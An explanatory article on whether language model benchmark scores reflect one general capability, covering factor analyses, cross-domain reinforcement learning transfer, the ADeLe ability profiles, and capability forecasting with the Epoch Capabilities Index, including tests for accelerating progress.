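Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, because each new model is better than the last at nearly everything. In the invented example, which describes a contingent world, two unrelated skills correlate at 0.9. Scores would differ noticeably between the worlds only if developers neglected some skill, and they have commercial reasons not to. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time were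 not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Claudiness could still be reconciled with a deep ability if developers differ in how well they prepare models for particular kinds of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave every model the same preparation before testing, by training it on one example from the benchmark and then on the remaining questions. The models' rankings on GSM8K and a similar test, MathQA, had differed, but they agreed much more closely after this preparation. Unequal preparation can therefore hide part of a common factor. However, GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, so the result doesn't show that rankings on mathematics and web search, for example, would also agree more closely.

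### Training one skill and testing the others

An experiment can test whether the common factor reflects a single underlying ability more directly than a table of scores can. If it does, training a model only on mathematics should improve its performance on everything, and if it doesn't, only its mathematics should improve. Several groups have tried this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

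Reinforcement learning in one domain improves performance in some other domains but not all. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, coding and science all benefited from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when models were trained on them directly. The suggested reason is that models have already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in their original training text, and reinforcement learning brings out this knowledge. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains transferred between mathematics and code, but found little evidence that they extended to less structured domains.

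Other experiments gave conflicting results even for closely related skills. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average puzzle scores from 9% to 24% with one set of problems and to 21% with another, but made the models worse at coding. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on logic and puzzles barely changed after training in other domains. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used the same mathematical data to train two base models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's scores rose while the other's fell.

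The extreme versions of the deep world and the contingent world are both wrong. A single ability behind every score could not produce gains in mathematics alongside losses in coding, and the extreme contingent world can't explain the transfer between mathematics and code. These experiments can't rule out a broad ability that forms while a model learns from its original training text, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may then mainly change which parts of that ability the model uses.

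### Abilities that leave no trace in the factors

The results of all these factor analyses depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a different way to measure AI capabilities, argues that this makes the number of factors a poor guide to the number of abilities. Factor analysis works on differences between models. If every model in a sample reads English fluently, reading doesn't help explain the differences in their scores, so no reading factor appears. The same happens with an ability that every model lacks. Psychologists can tolerate this problem because the human population changes slowly, but the population of language models changes greatly from one year to the next.

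The common factor depends just as much on the choice of tests, because it can't reflect an ability that no benchmark requires. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a memory game in which they search boxes for hidden tokens. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. The ten benchmarks in their factor analysis hardly test this kind of visual tracking, so their single factor could not have revealed the weakness.

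The ADeLe Team attributes the conflicting factor counts of one (Ilić), two (Burnham) and three (Burnell and colleagues) to changing models and narrow sets of tests, but the studies' different criteria also contributed. The Team also considers it inconsistent to believe that models have only one to three abilities and that their skills are "jagged" (strong in some places and surprisingly weak in others). This objection applies to anyone who treats the factors as a complete list of abilities. But a general factor that explains 75% of the variance is compatible with jaggedness, because the other 25% leaves plenty of room for uneven skills.

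The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a question demands. It uses a model's results on rated questions to build a profile of the model's abilities, then uses the profile to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. The team measured accuracy as the chance that a question the model got right had been given a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong, where guessing would score 50%. For 15 models facing unfamiliar tasks, accuracy ranged from 73% to 85%. This approach can detect an ability that all models share or lack, provided it is among the 18. It doesn't show that the abilities are independent, and a factor analysis of the profiles could still find one dominant factor.

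## How well does one capability score forecast future progress?

Observational scaling laws start from a model's benchmark scores, so forecasting the performance of a model that hasn't been built also requires predicting its capability score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether a model's release date is enough to predict that score.

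### From release date to benchmark score

The method first fits a straight line to the capability scores of frontier models (those that beat every earlier model) against release date. It then fits a logistic curve that converts capability into a score on one benchmark.

Suppose the best capability score is 1,200 at the start of 2025 and rises by 100 a year, and the logit of a benchmark score is (capability − 1,300)/50. The forecast benchmark score is then 12% at the start of 2025, 50% a year later and 88% a year after that.

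If capability rises linearly with time and a benchmark score is a logistic function of capability, then the score is also a logistic function of time, so fitting scores directly to dates would give a forecast of the same shape. Estimating capability first helps only because it lets the forecast use more data. The linear fit can include models that were never tested on the benchmark, and the logistic fit can include models that were never at the frontier.

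Pimpale and colleagues tried two capability scores: the first principal component of several benchmarks, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Their backtest covered 38 models with Elo ratings and scores on six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted these models by release date into four groups, fitted the formulas to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for frontier models, in percentage points.

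| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using a capability score as an intermediate step cut the error of date-based forecasts by a quarter to a third. But each group had only nine or ten models, few of them at the frontier, and some test periods lasted just two months. With so little data, the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 is too small to mean much. The leaderboard also covers only models with downloadable weights, so its best models trailed the actual frontier.

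A second comparison used all the models and took their capability scores as known, so it tested only the logistic curve. The error was 6.8 points with the first component and 8.0 with Elo, against 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. This is better evidence that a capability score is useful, but the comparison did not test the harder step of predicting that score.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because nearly all frontier models have a rating, while few companies still publish training compute. They predicted that in January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems checked by people, with a simple set-up and 87% with the best one. The set-up, meaning the tools and instructions around the model, makes a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple tools and 62% with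 the best public set-up.

The higher forecast was close, but the lower one was far off. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a command line and a file editor, and 82.0% when the model made several attempts in parallel. In November, it reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison with the simple set-up is not exact, because Pimpale and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 messages. They had also warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for the new reasoning models.

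Some of the other forecasts had ranges so wide that almost any outcome would fit them. The central estimate for when models would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by placing old and new benchmarks on one scale:

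score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The method needs some models that have taken more than one benchmark. In this invented example, only model Q has taken both:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
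|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – |
| Q | 88% | 12% |
| R | – | 50% |

Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks and the easy one has difficulty 0. On the easy benchmark, P's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0, and Q's 88% gives it a capability of 2. Q scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4, which is 2 units above Q's capability. R scores 50% on it, so R's capability is also 4. P and R have no test in common, but they are 4 units apart on the same scale, and R should score 98% on the easy benchmark. Estimating α as well would take more models tested on both benchmarks.

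Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1, because otherwise the scale could shift or stretch without changing any predicted score. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

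This calculation doesn't use release dates, but the best models' capability scores still rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). If the trend continues, the best models will score about 4.4 by October 2028.

As a check, Ho and colleagues fitted the line only to models released before September 2024. They chose this date as a hard test because the first reasoning models arrived that month. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

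The rate of progress could also change if its causes change. Ho and colleagues used Llama models of different sizes to estimate how much capability increases with compute. They concluded that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, and growth in training compute would add the remaining 0.25 or so. On these figures, progress would slow by nearly half if compute stopped growing. The split between algorithms and compute is very uncertain, though, because the estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

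### From capability to time horizons

A capability of 4.4 has no obvious meaning. Ho and colleagues therefore convert capability into a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate. The evaluation group METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models with both scores and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. With time in minutes, the formula is:

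time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, but not all of the paper's conversions agree with it. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so it doubles about every four months. The main text gives five months, although a footnote gives four. Five months would fit a trend of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the interval.

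The paper converts the projection for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. At 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. Getting 17 weeks requires counting all 24 hours of each day and starting from about 4.5 units. An extra 0.1 units lengthens the time horizon by 45%, so a small error in the capability score causes a large error in the horizon. The projected horizon is more than 600 times the one the formula gives for GPT-5, far outside the range in which anyone had checked the formula.

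Forecasts based on one capability score are becoming harder to check against newer models. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

Epoch AI uses the same method for its regularly updated index, the ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so the trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 ECI points a year. The table extends that trend from GPT-5's score in August 2025 and compares it with later record scores. Those scores come from Epoch AI, except in the last row, which uses Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

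| Model | Release | 2025 trend | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166.5 | 174 |

The projection was accurate to within about 2.5 points for ten months, and then Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than 7 points above it. Even at 0.67 units a year, the top of the 2025 interval, the projected score would have been only about 170.

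Epoch AI's newer trend, fitted to reasoning models released up to June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. It predicts a score of 168.0 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2's record score is at the very edge of that interval. The previous record, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was well inside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI may be speeding up AI research, but they treat the new record as a single data point.

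Revisions to the index can also move a score by a few points. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, not 169. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. In November 2026 it also changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). This moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. With the new method, Epoch AI can calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were level at the top of the index in October, and the probability that Astra is more capable is 72%.

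### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues also designed a test for acceleration. It finds the date when the trend in the best scores changes most clearly, and raises an alarm if the slope after that date is at least twice the slope before it. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, the alarm came within two or three months under realistic conditions. But in simulations with no acceleration, the test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

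An alarm is therefore weak evidence that progress has doubled in speed. Suppose the chance of a doubling is 20% and the test never misses one. In 100 such situations, the test would give 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would raise the chance of a doubling from 20% to only about 40%.

On the real data, the test detected a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The increase, a factor of 1.95, was just short of the alarm threshold. Epoch AI later estimated that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared.

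In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. If the first explanation is right, progress has sped up on the kinds of task developers train models for, but not on all tasks.

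### Is the scale linear?

Any claim about the speed of progress depends on the scale. Epoch AI calls the ECI linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The benchmark scores do not require this. Suppose we replace capability and difficulty with c = e^C and d = e^D. The formula becomes:

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

Replacing each capability score with its exponential leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, as long as the formula that converts capability into benchmark scores is adjusted to match. A model series with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in successive years on the original scale has capabilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

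The first scale is preferable for practical reasons. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor at every level. Capability on this scale also rises roughly linearly with time, the logarithm of compute and the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the trends easy to extend. However, equal steps on the scale don't necessarily represent equal gains in other respects. Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

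A sudden acceleration is less open to this objection than a gradual one. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But it can remove a gradual acceleration completely. Sudden and gradual accelerations are hard to tell apart with so few record-setting models. Epoch AI's current trends are based on 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning models.

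The benchmarks behind the scale also change over time. Scores for older models depend on tests such as WinoGrande and HellaSwag, while scores for recent models depend on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A rise in the index may therefore reflect different skills in different years. Ho and colleagues also say their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Using the same benchmarks throughout would not work, because benchmarks saturate.

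### What one score leaves out

Ho and colleagues found the kind of specialization that Burnham called Claudiness. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. A forecast for one of these benchmarks could be too high for one company's models and too low for another's, even if the forecast of general capability were perfect.

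Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower general score. The separate scores show this difference, but they use fewer benchmarks than the general index.

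A high ECI also does not mean that a model can do a person's job. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the models could not yet automate this work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported the same result for the two models that now lead the index. Neither these two nor the other four models in the test met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.
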